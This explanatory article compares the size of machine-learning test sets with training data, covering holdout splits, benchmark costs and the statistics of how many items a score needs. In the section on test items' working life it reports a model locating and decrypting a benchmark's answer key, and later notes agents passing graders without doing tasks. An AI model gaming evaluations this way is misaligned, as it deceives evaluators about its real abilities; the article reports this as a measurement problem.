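# Size and coverage of test sets compared with training data in machine learning

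## Training data, test data and the gap between their sizes

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. The resulting program, called a model, contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples. Training data is everything developers fit the parameters to. A model can fit its training data closely and still fail on anything new, so researchers measure it on a test set, or evaluation set, made up of items kept out of training. Each test item is one question or task with a way of grading the answer.

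For most of the history of machine learning, the training set was between two and a few dozen times as large as the test set. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, it can be millions or billions of times as large, depending on how one counts. Developers train these models on tens of trillions of tokens, the units of text a model reads, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. They then test the models on sets of thirty to about fourteen thousand items.

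Developers usually train several versions of a model, with different designs or settings, and choose one using a validation set, a group of items kept separate from the training and test sets. The chosen version will look slightly better on the validation set than it really is, because part of its lead is luck, so a careful developer leaves the test set untouched until the choice is final. Researchers call a test set a benchmark when it comes with a fixed procedure and scoring method so that they can compare many models on it.

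### The holdout method

In the holdout method, researchers train a model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. To test a model that labels photographs, for example, they shuffle a collection of labelled photographs, set some aside, train on the remainder, and count how many of the set-aside photographs the model labels correctly. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, summarizes the practice as a recipe in which researchers may do anything they like with the training set and then rank the models by their results on the test set.

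Accuracy on the training photographs would be worthless as a measure. A program that merely stored each of them with its label would score 100 per cent and have no answer for a new one. Accuracy on the set-aside photographs is informative for a reason that takes only a few lines to state. Suppose the n test items come independently from some source D, and the researcher has fixed the model f before looking at any of them. The score is

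test accuracy = (number of test items that f answers correctly) / n

The model f has the same chance, a, of answering each test item correctly as it has on any fresh item from D. Its average score over n test items therefore has expected value a, with no systematic error, and tends towards a as n grows. This argument does not depend on the number of training examples.

The two most important conditions are that the test items have had no influence on the model and that they come from the source whose items one cares about. Shuffling a single collection before splitting it into training and test sets automatically meets the second condition, but that condition fails across collections. In an essay of the same title, Hardt notes that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even between similar ones. The ranking of models is much more stable. Researchers built a dataset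 called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could. When they trained the main model designs of the period on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Breaking the first condition has turned out to do less harm than one would expect from theory. Strictly, the guarantee no longer holds once developers see their scores and adjust their models in response. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants compete to build the best predictor for a given dataset. During each competition, entrants repeatedly checked their progress against a holdout set, which determined a public ranking. The organisers used a separate test set only once, to decide the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence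 of substantial overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of particular items and so performs worse on new ones.

### The classical proportions

When training and test data come from one collection, the model cannot learn from the examples set aside for testing. mlr3book, a textbook on machine learning in the programming language R, explains that if too little data is left for training, the tested model is weaker than the final one its developers will build from all the data, so the score is too low. It also warns that the score from a small test set depends heavily on which examples happen to be in it. The book's rule of thumb is to use two thirds of the data for training and one third for testing. Another common convention is 80/20, or four training examples for each test example.

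The best-known collections used smaller test shares. MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits from the 1990s, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, a ratio of six to one. ImageNet, in the version used for the annual image-recognition contests of the 2010s, has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, a training-to-test ratio of about thirteen to one. The test share thus fell from a third to about a fourteenth before language models arrived, although ImageNet has ten times as many test images as MNIST.

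Researchers used MNIST's test set of 10,000 digit images as a benchmark for years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods reach about 99.87 per cent accuracy on it, which leaves about 13 images misclassified. Scores this high no longer distinguish the leading models from one another, a state researchers call saturation.

All of these proportions are ways to divide a fixed supply of examples. They are little help in deciding how many test items a score needs, because a score's reliability depends on the number of items, not on their share of the data. When training and testing no longer draw on the same supply, the original reason for a fixed proportion disappears.

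### Training data and test data from different hands

Language models removed that competition. The first and largest stage of their training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. The text already contains the answers, since the correct prediction is whatever token comes next. The Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from a research group in Abu Dhabi on six fully open language models, describes a document as a dataset in its own right, in which each token is a label for the text before it. In post-training, developers then train the model on worked examples, preferences between answers, and graded tasks to shape how it behaves.

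People had to label both the training and the test pictures in a collection such as ImageNet, and the cost of both grew together. Next-token prediction removed the need for people to label training data, as Hardt's essay points out, and companies gathered whatever text they could find on the internet. Somebody still has to write each test question and establish its answer.

At the same time, different groups came to control the training data and the test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that the designer of an evaluation generally used to specify both the training set and the test set. Now model developers choose the training data, which they often do not release, and other people write the tests, which they often do release. For example, DeepSeek (2026) compares its pretrained models on 24 benchmarks in its report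 on the DeepSeek-V4 models, and other groups created all 24.

Training on web text weakens both conditions behind the holdout method. An outside evaluator who cannot see the training data cannot be sure that the test items stayed out of it. The test items also no longer come from the same source as the training text. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that students collected from freely available material. A score on it estimates how often a model correctly answers questions of that kind. How far that estimate applies to anything else the model learned from the web cannot be determined from the size of the test set.

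Laboratories still use the holdout method, but for a narrower purpose. To choose a mixture of pretraining text, the Institute of Foundation Models trained 33 small models on each of three candidate mixtures. The team measured each model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text, on held-out validation sets from the same categories of data. They extrapolated the losses to full-sized models and used the results to estimate benchmark scores. The estimates favoured a mixture rich in web text, and the team adopted it, although it had scored worst of the three in trials with models of 1.5 billion parameters. The training and validation text shared a source, as in the classical case, but the validation sets measured only text prediction. The team used benchmarks to find out whether the models could answer exam questions or repair software.

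### Counting the gap

Pretraining sets have grown quickly. Tramel, who keeps a list of training-set sizes for open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), records 8.1 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 and 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 that December. DeepSeek reports 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about four times as many as for V2. Tramel lists similar figures for two models from spring 2025, with 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models and about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 190,000 years to read 33 trillion tokens.

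The test sets are far smaller. The table lists several that DeepSeek used, with the number of pretraining tokens per test item. The sizes of the three MMLU sets and GPQA Diamond come from Hardt's essay and Wolfe's *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*. The other sizes come from DeepSeek's report.

| Test set | Contents | Items | Pretraining tokens of DeepSeek-V4-Pro per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 14,042 | 2.4 billion |
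| MMLU-Pro | Harder version with up to ten answer options | about 12,000 | 2.8 billion |
| MMLU-Redux | Subset of MMLU that experts re-checked by hand | 5,700 | 5.8 billion |
| Putnam-200 | University competition problems, for formal proof | 200 | 165 billion |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 198 | 167 billion |
| Internal Codeforces set | Programming-contest problems | 114 | 289 billion |
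| Internal office tasks | Professional work in Chinese, from 13 industries | 30 | 1.1 trillion |
| Internal coding tasks | Work from DeepSeek's own engineers | 30 | 1.1 trillion |

The smallest test sets contain the most realistic work. For the coding tasks, DeepSeek collected about 200 candidate tasks from more than 50 of its engineers and kept 30 after checking their quality. Each task therefore counts for more than three percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 67 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed 70 per cent, a difference of one task.

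The table divides tokens by questions, which mixes units. To compare like with like, one has to put a length on the questions. Take MMLU, rounded to 14,000 questions, and assume that each runs to 100 tokens with its answer options:

14,000 questions × 100 tokens = 1.4 million test tokens

33 trillion training tokens ÷ 1.4 million test tokens ≈ 24 million

That makes roughly one test token for every 24 million training tokens. At 50 tokens a question it would be one for every 47 million, and at 200 tokens one for every 12 million, so the assumed length matters little at this scale. MMLU is useful here only for its size because it is saturated. The pretrained DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 90.1 per cent on it, above the 89.8 per cent that "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" estimates for human experts.

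In an 80/20 split with 33 trillion tokens of training data, the test set would contain about 8 trillion tokens, or more than 80 billion questions of the length assumed for MMLU.

Developers use many benchmarks at once, so a fair comparison should count them together. The Institute of Foundation Models keeps a registry of 208 benchmarks and checks its training data for copies of their test items. If each benchmark were as large as MMLU, which is a generous assumption, together they would hold about 290 million tokens. The institute pretrained four of its six models on 22 trillion tokens, which would be about 75,000 training tokens for every test token. That ratio is far below 24 million but still thousands of times the ratio for ImageNet.

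### How the unit changes the ratio

Token counts are convenient because developers publish them, but training data can also be counted in documents. The Institute of Foundation Models sorted 7.75 billion web documents, containing 6.75 trillion tokens, by quality and topic. That collection is 4.8 million times as large as MMLU when both are measured in tokens, but only about 550,000 times as large when its documents are counted against MMLU's questions. The second ratio is smaller because the average document has about 870 tokens, nearly nine times the length assumed for a question.

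Both counts measure volume, and volume can grow without much new content. The institute's mathematical data began with about 250 million distinct problems. Two language models wrote roughly 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions to them. The team then had a model rewrite part of this material as study guides and dialogues, which added about 2.1 trillion tokens. All 3.3 trillion tokens derive from the same problems, and simple procedures had generated over 80 per cent of those. Questions about large prime numbers made up only 4 per cent of the problems but accounted for more than half of the solutions that exceeded the length limit. A test set scaled to the number of tokens would therefore be much larger than one scaled to the number of different kinds of problem.

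Agent tasks can make a test set much larger in tokens than its number of items suggests. In these tasks the model takes many steps with tools, for example to fix a bug in a code repository, and the written instructions are a small part of what it reads and produces. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, has 500 such tasks. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a context of up to 512,000 tokens for each. If every attempt filled that context, the test would involve about 256 million tokens, or one test token for every 130,000 pretraining tokens. Measured in tokens, these 500 tasks would be a far larger test than 14,000 exam questions, despite having far fewer items.

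Size can also be measured in hours of human work. GPQA is a set of science questions written by people with or working towards doctorates, and meant to be hard even for someone with a search engine. According to Wolfe, two experts in the field answered each question to check it, and three people from other fields then tried it with full internet access, spending nearly 40 minutes each on average. Those three attempts alone add up to almost two hours per question, or close to 900 hours for the 448 questions in the main set.

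The hours of work behind the training data can only be guessed. At 1,000 words an hour, writing 33 trillion tokens of text would take about 25 billion hours, or about 28 million times as long as GPQA's outside checks. In tokens, at 100 per question, the training data is about 740 million times as large as the same 448 questions, so the ratio in tokens is more than twenty times the ratio in hours. The guess of 25 billion hours is also high, because machines wrote part of the text in modern training sets and the people who wrote the rest were not working for the developer. Counting only the hours people spent preparing data for a model would make the ratio much smaller, but developers rarely publish the figures needed to do this.

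### Smaller gaps in post-training

The size gap depends as much on the stage of training as on the unit. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective data, which continued the pretraining. The last round of fine-tuning, on example conversations and task records, used 330 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. For all the stages after pretraining, the Institute of Foundation Models assembled 106 million documents and records of agents at work. That is about 7,500 for each MMLU question, compared with 550,000 for the web collection.

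The numbers are smaller still in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic check grades the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Each training task has the same parts as a test item. For coding, the institute started from a corpus of more than 20 million merged changes to public software projects. Each task needed the code as it stood before a change, an instruction, a closed environment in which the project's tests would run, and a grading program. The team accepted a task only if the grading program failed the original code and passed the known solution. About 64,000 tasks passed validation, and the team judged 38,000 good enough for reinforcement learning.

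A set of 38,000 training tasks is 76 times the size of SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. That ratio is about six times the one for ImageNet but far below the pretraining ratio, which is in the millions. The comparison holds for tasks but not for tokens, because a model attempts each task repeatedly in reinforcement learning. The institute's settings ranged from 8 attempts per task for instruction-following to 128 for tool use.

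For some narrow skills, the training set is no larger than a typical benchmark. The institute wrote 908 tasks to teach a model to hand parts of a coding job to a second copy of itself, and these yielded 3,041 training records. It produced 700 for making existing software run faster.

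## Why test sets stay small

Test sets are smaller than pretraining data mostly because each test item needs a verified answer or a working grader, while pretraining text needs neither. This explains less of the difference between test sets and the graded tasks used in reinforcement learning, since those tasks also need graders and developers still build them by the tens of thousands. How much a developer gains from adding one more task explains more of that difference. The shortage of qualified writers, the cost of running tests and the short useful life of test items mainly limit the number of difficult and realistic items.

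### The cost of a verified answer

Even a quick check by a person becomes unaffordable at the scale of pretraining. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark on finding relevant documents and images, annotators judged whether the answers to existing questions were correct. They took an average of 10 minutes per question, and a second person took another 4 to validate it. At the base pay of $7 an hour, that comes to about $1.63 a question, not counting the cost of writing new ones. At the same rate, checking the 80 billion questions in an 80/20 split would cost about $130 billion.

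Realistic tasks cost more because they seldom have a single right answer. Graders often use a rubric, a list of criteria the work must meet. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of professional work for AI agents, 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks and their 32,274 criteria, about 31 per task. The experts judged whether each task was realistic and feasible, and recommended 3,842 changes to the criteria, roughly one for every eight criteria. The final benchmark has 406 tasks.

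Test items written by experts can also contain errors. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. Epoch first estimated that 7 per cent of the problems had errors, as it recalled in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026, after an audit, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, together 42 per cent of the set, according to the change log of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Models scored higher across the board on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed similar, as Epoch reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

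### Who can write a hard enough item

The cost of a test item depends heavily on who writes it. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal advice, 16 undergraduates drafted 800 consultations for a preliminary study and earned $560 in total, or 70 cents a draft. Two experts with master's degrees in law then spent 15 hours each reviewing the drafts at $15 an hour, which cost another $450.

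Software engineering test sets are at the expensive end of the scale. Nick Heiner, an engineer at Surge AI, estimated in an August 2026 talk that a good test set for coding agents needs about 1,000 tasks, each taking 60 hours of an engineer's time. With engineers costing $500,000 a year, that comes to nearly $15 million, or $15,000 a task, as Huxiu reported in *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026). Surge sells this kind of data, so the estimate may be high, but other projects also use a great deal of expert labour. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in consulting, banking and law, has about 480 tasks and 256 expert contributors, who average 12.9 years' experience. Candidates for *Xpertbench* (2026) had to pass an examination in their field and complete a trial task before contributing.

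As models improve, fewer people can write questions hard enough to test them, and in mathematics almost none are left. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 models were solving problems meant for top human experts. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the three lower tiers of the corrected FrontierMath and 88 per cent on the hardest tier.

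Epoch has turned to problems that nobody has solved. Working mathematicians propose them, and Epoch accepts one only if a program can verify a solution, so that nobody has to read a long proof after every attempt. Paying mathematicians is still the main cost, according to *About FrontierMath*, because the problems and their verifying programs take so much labour. Requiring that a program can verify solutions also favours problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm, many of them in combinatorics and number theory, and leaves out many important questions.

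If no program can grade the answers, people have to. In First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, human referees graded each answer to ten problems on a scale from flawless to rejected (Harvard FAS). The best model got six or seven of the ten basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they call this practice "detrimental to the science of mathematics". They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to bring new methods, which mathematicians would discuss, simplify and eventually teach. Now, they say, companies often rush to announce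 solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They accept, however, that AI could advance genuine mathematical understanding.

The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). One response came from Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who predicted that the objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians had already adjusted to computer-assisted proofs and to arguments too long for any one person to absorb. Others were harsher than the medallists. After OpenAI released manuscripts on several high-profile problems on 6 October, the Association for Human Mathematics accused the company of ignoring its own advisers (*AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents*, 2026). An advisory group of mathematicians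 had said that AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models.

Huxiu's article credits the medallists with warnings about contaminated benchmarks and dwindling problems, but neither is in the declaration. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had raised the second point separately in a thread on 8 September, where he wrote that AI users were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (Tao, 2026). Hard problems in general will not run out. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) points out that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after massive computation, and that difficulty has no upper limit. But test writers lack a way to pick problems just beyond the reach of current models. In the September thread, Tao saw no clear line between problems that AI can and cannot solve, partly because companies do not disclose their failures.

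### The cost of running a test

Writing a test item is a one-time expense, but running it costs money again for every new model. The EvalEval Coalition, an AI evaluation group, added up these costs in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026), published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Running GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, once on a leading model can cost $2,829.

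The next table shows the price of one full evaluation divided by the number of items. The last row comes from Epoch AI, which also tests models on 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. It allows each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The other rows use the coalition's figures, taking the most expensive configuration where costs vary.

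| Benchmark | Items | Cost of one evaluation | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | up to $1,610 | $5 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software issues | up to $1,600 | $32 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | $73 |
| PaperBench | 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 | $475 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 unsolved problems | up to $20,400 | $300 |

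At PaperBench's price per item, a test as long as MMLU would cost about $6.7 million for each model.

One run per task is often not enough, because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the success rate can fall from 60 per cent on a single run to 25 per cent when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Researchers can cut a set of exam questions to a hundredth of its size and keep nearly the same ranking of models, but for agent tasks the saving is at most 3.5-fold.

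These running costs limit independent testing far more than testing by developers. The coalition puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million, so even $320,000 is less than 1 per cent of it, and developers can pay that easily. Universities, journalists and government safety institutes often don't have that much to spend.

In some fields, testing costs more than training. The Well is a collection of 16 datasets of scientific simulations, from fluid flow to supernova explosions. To judge one model design on it, researchers train the design on each dataset at five learning rates, a setting that controls how far each step of training changes the parameters. Each run takes 12 hours on an H100, a processor used for AI:

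16 datasets × 5 learning rates = 80 training runs

80 training runs × 12 hours = 960 processor-hours

The full evaluation costs about $2,400, 80 times as much as a single training run, because it consists of 80 training runs. It does not use an unusually large test set, and it costs a quarter as much as PaperBench.

Pythia is a closer parallel to commercial language models. The research group EleutherAI released 16 models in this family with 154 checkpoints each, which are copies saved at different points in training. Testing every checkpoint means running the same benchmarks 2,464 times. According to Perlitz and colleagues, whom the coalition cites, evaluating checkpoints this way may cost more than pretraining. The expense of this repetition gives developers a reason to keep their test sets short, since each additional item would add 2,464 more answers to generate.

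### The working life of a test item

Developers can reuse training text for later models, but a test item loses much of its value once its answer is public. According to Huxiu, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, the model identified the benchmark, found a copy of the encrypted answers online and decrypted all 1,266. Epoch keeps all but 12 of its FrontierMath problems private. It also retires its open problems once someone solves them, because a later solution would no longer be a discovery.

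Replacement therefore limits the size a test set can reach on a given budget. If a developer spends B a year on new items, each item costs c, and an item stays useful for L years on average, the number of useful items settles at

N = B × L / c

Heiner expects about a third of the coding tasks to need replacing every year, which gives them an average life of three years. A budget of $5 million a year then maintains

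$5 million × 3 / $15,000 = 1,000 tasks

If the tasks lasted only one year, the same budget would maintain 333 tasks. Short-lived tasks seem common. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks being created and solved "with clockwork regularity".

### What developers gain from another task

A task for reinforcement learning has the same parts as a test item, so a developer can use a new one for training or for testing. Training on it may improve the model, while adding it to a test set lets the developer measure the model's ability slightly more precisely. After a few hundred items, that extra precision is often of little use.

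AI developers spend heavily on training tasks. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, cites a September 2025 report in the technology publication The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks over the following year. Scale AI, a supplier of training data, had revenues above $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. These figures exclude what the same developers spend on tests, so they do not give a ratio of training to test spending. Still, cost alone does not seem to explain test sets of a few hundred items, since Heiner's set of 1,000 tasks would cost 1.5 per cent of $1 billion.

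The computing costs of training also give developers a reason to use their best tasks for training instead of testing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that developers will soon spend a few thousand dollars on computation for each training task, and argues that poor tasks would waste that money. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning holds for any developer that spends that much on computation per task.

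The Institute of Foundation Models' 38,000 coding tasks for reinforcement learning are more direct evidence that developers can build many graded tasks when existing software supplies the tests.

### Test items written by models

Language models can now do much of this work. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a benchmark of Korean law, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers and did a first check. Each legal expert then revised 20 items and rated 60 for about $75, or less than a dollar an item. Models can also find mistakes that experts have missed. Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, and people reviewed the problems thoroughly before it released the corrected version.

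The final review of the answer key matters most when the model that writes the items is related to the model taking the test. Suppose both have learned that a claim expires after three years when the legal limit is two. The first writes "three years" into the answer key, the second gives the same answer, and the grader marks it correct. A model that correctly answers "two years" loses the point. Generating another thousand items would make the score more precise but wouldn't remove this error, so someone has to compare the key with the law.

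Mathematics partly avoids this problem because an answer can be much easier to check than to find. A program can multiply two large prime numbers and give a model the product to factor. It can produce unlimited items this way and grade them instantly, but they all test the same narrow skill. Tao similarly notes that anyone can generate endless open research problems by asking for ever more distant digits of pi, but that most would teach mathematicians nothing.

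Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, widens the range of problems that a computer can grade. If a proof passes Lean's checks, it proves the statement exactly as written. It may still prove the wrong thing if the original problem was mistranslated into Lean. Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of its 68 Erdős problems. These translations passed an initial review, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that errors may remain.

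Graders for agent tasks need the same scrutiny, because models find ways to pass without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this as a leading concern in training. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the original airline tasks in τ-bench. Adding more tasks with the same grader would have barely changed that figure.

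## How many test items a reliable score needs

If a model answers about 80 per cent of questions correctly, a test of about 250 items will usually measure its accuracy to within five percentage points, and about 6,100 items will measure it to within one. These numbers are the same whether developers trained the model on a thousand examples or on 33 trillion tokens. They apply when the items are independent and graded correctly. Test writers may need several times as many items if the items share sources, or if they are comparing two models with nearly equal scores.

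The precision of a measured score is how close it is likely to be to the score on unlimited items from the same source. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this second score generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions. A score can be exactly right for GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and still be several points off for science questions of that kind. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

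### The standard error

Let p be the model's accuracy on unlimited items, and suppose a grader gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With probability p the result is 1, which is 1 − p above the average. With probability 1 − p it is 0, which is p below the average. The variance, or average squared distance from the average, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent items add up, so the total over n items has variance n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the score divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

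standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Unless n is small, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95 times in 100. The 95 per cent margin is therefore 1.96 standard errors. For a model with 80 per cent accuracy, the margin is as follows.

| Test set | Items | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
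| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. MMLU has 71 times as many items as GPQA Diamond, but its margin is only about one-eighth as large.

Solving the same formula for n gives the number of items to plan for. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, calculate that a test needs about 246 items for an expected accuracy of 80 per cent and a margin of five points. A margin of one point would require 6,147. The number is highest for a model that gets half the items right, at 9,604 for a margin of one point, and falls as accuracy approaches 0 or 100 per cent.

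### Hoeffding's bound

The standard error depends on p, which nobody knows before the test, and the factor of 1.96 rests on an approximation. A bound that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 avoids both problems. For n independent items, the probability that the score misses p by e or more is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability d and solving for n gives

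n ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For an error of one point (e = 0.01) at 95 per cent confidence (d = 0.05):

ln(40) / 0.0002 = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,445 items

This is three times the 6,147 items calculated from the standard error, because the bound has to hold for every accuracy and test set size.

Neither formula includes the size of the training set. A developer who trains a new model on ten times as much data can measure its accuracy on the same kind of question just as precisely with the same number of items. The extra data may give the model abilities that these items don't test, but more items of the same kind wouldn't test them either.

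The bound also extends to many models. If researchers fix k models before seeing any results, the probability that at least one score is off by e or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the total below d, they give each model a failure probability of d/k:

n ≥ ln(2k/d) / (2e²)

For 100 models this comes to 41,471 items, and for a million models it comes to about 87,500. Testing a million models instead of one takes less than five times as many items, because the number of items grows with the logarithm of k, the number of models. The calculation doesn't cover models that developers choose or adjust after seeing earlier scores.

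### Telling two models apart

People usually read benchmark scores to find out which of two models is better. When the models are tested on different items, the errors in both scores affect the comparison. Much of that error cancels out if both models answer the same items, because a hard item tends to lower both scores.

Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions. Model A gets 415 right (83 per cent) and model B gets 400 right (80 per cent). Treating the scores as separate measurements gives a margin of 4.8 points on the difference, so a three-point lead could easily be luck. Now suppose that both models were right on 385 questions and wrong on 70, A alone was right on 30, and B alone on 15. The models disagreed on 45 questions, or 9 per cent. The standard error of a paired comparison is

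√( (share of items with disagreement − gap²) / n ) = √( (0.09 − 0.0009) / 500 ) ≈ 1.3 points

The margin is now 2.6 points, less than the three-point lead. Others can do this calculation only if the developers publish results for each question, not just the two totals.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparison wherever possible and shows how to plan a test around it. The planning relies on statistical power, the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the number of questions is

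n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / (gap)²

where v is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a single question. With v = 1/9, a gap of three points requires about 969 questions. Miller concludes that new test sets should have at least 1,000.

That figure applies when chance plays no part in a model's answers. The value 1/9 comes from an example in which question difficulty is spread evenly, the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator knows each model's exact probability of answering each question correctly. If each model instead gives one right-or-wrong answer per question, with the other assumptions unchanged, v rises to 4/9 and the test needs almost 3,900 questions. With GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the smallest gap such a test could reliably detect is about 13 points. Miller calculates that ten answers per question from each model would reduce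 this to about 7.5 points.

Miller also gives a fictional example in which the model "Galleon" leads "Dreadnought" by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark with 5,000 questions. Dreadnought leads by about three points on two others, one with 164 questions and one with 250 questions translated into several languages, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant.

NAAIMES, an international AI evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, also recommends this kind of planning in its official guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check a benchmark's statistical power and to choose the number of items and repeated trials by weighing power against budget.

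Much smaller sets are enough to detect large changes. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests 100 examples as a practical lower limit for an early-stage application built on a language model. At 80 per cent accuracy, that gives a margin of error of nearly eight percentage points. In one experiment, adding generic rules to a prompt cut a model's passes on a test of citing documents from 26 out of 30 to 9. Even 30 cases can reveal a fall of that size, although these were not fully independent because Commey had generated them from fewer handwritten cases.

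### Items that share a source

Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten about separate passages. If each source supplies m items, and the results for items from the same source have a correlation of ρ, then

equivalent number of independent items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

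With ρ = 0 every item counts in full, and with ρ = 1 each source counts as a single item.

Miller measured the effect using results from Anthropic's models. The last column of the table gives the number of items divided by the square of the increase in standard error.

| Test set | Items | Sources | Increase in standard error | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 times | about 1,030 |
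| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 times | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 questions, translated | 1.88 times | about 710 |

RACE-H has little more than a third as many questions as DROP but is worth nearly three times as many independent items.

Variants of a single problem overlap even more. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. Scores on repeated draws of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. With only ten templates, a gap of ten points between two models could therefore be noise. The correlation between variants was 0.74, so going from five to ten variants per template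 reduces the standard deviation by only about 2 per cent. Using a program to produce thousands of variants adds very little precision unless test writers also write more templates.

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and the typical correlation is only about 0.04. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The 3.5-point margin calculated earlier assumes all 500 tasks are independent, so it is too narrow for a claim about software projects in general.

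Evaluators can estimate this effect before they run a test. Qiu used the public results of ten earlier systems on SWE-bench Verified to predict how much the standard deviation would grow with fewer projects. For a typical system among the other 119, the prediction was within 3 per cent as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The error was larger for some systems because the correlation varies from system to system.

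### Variation between runs

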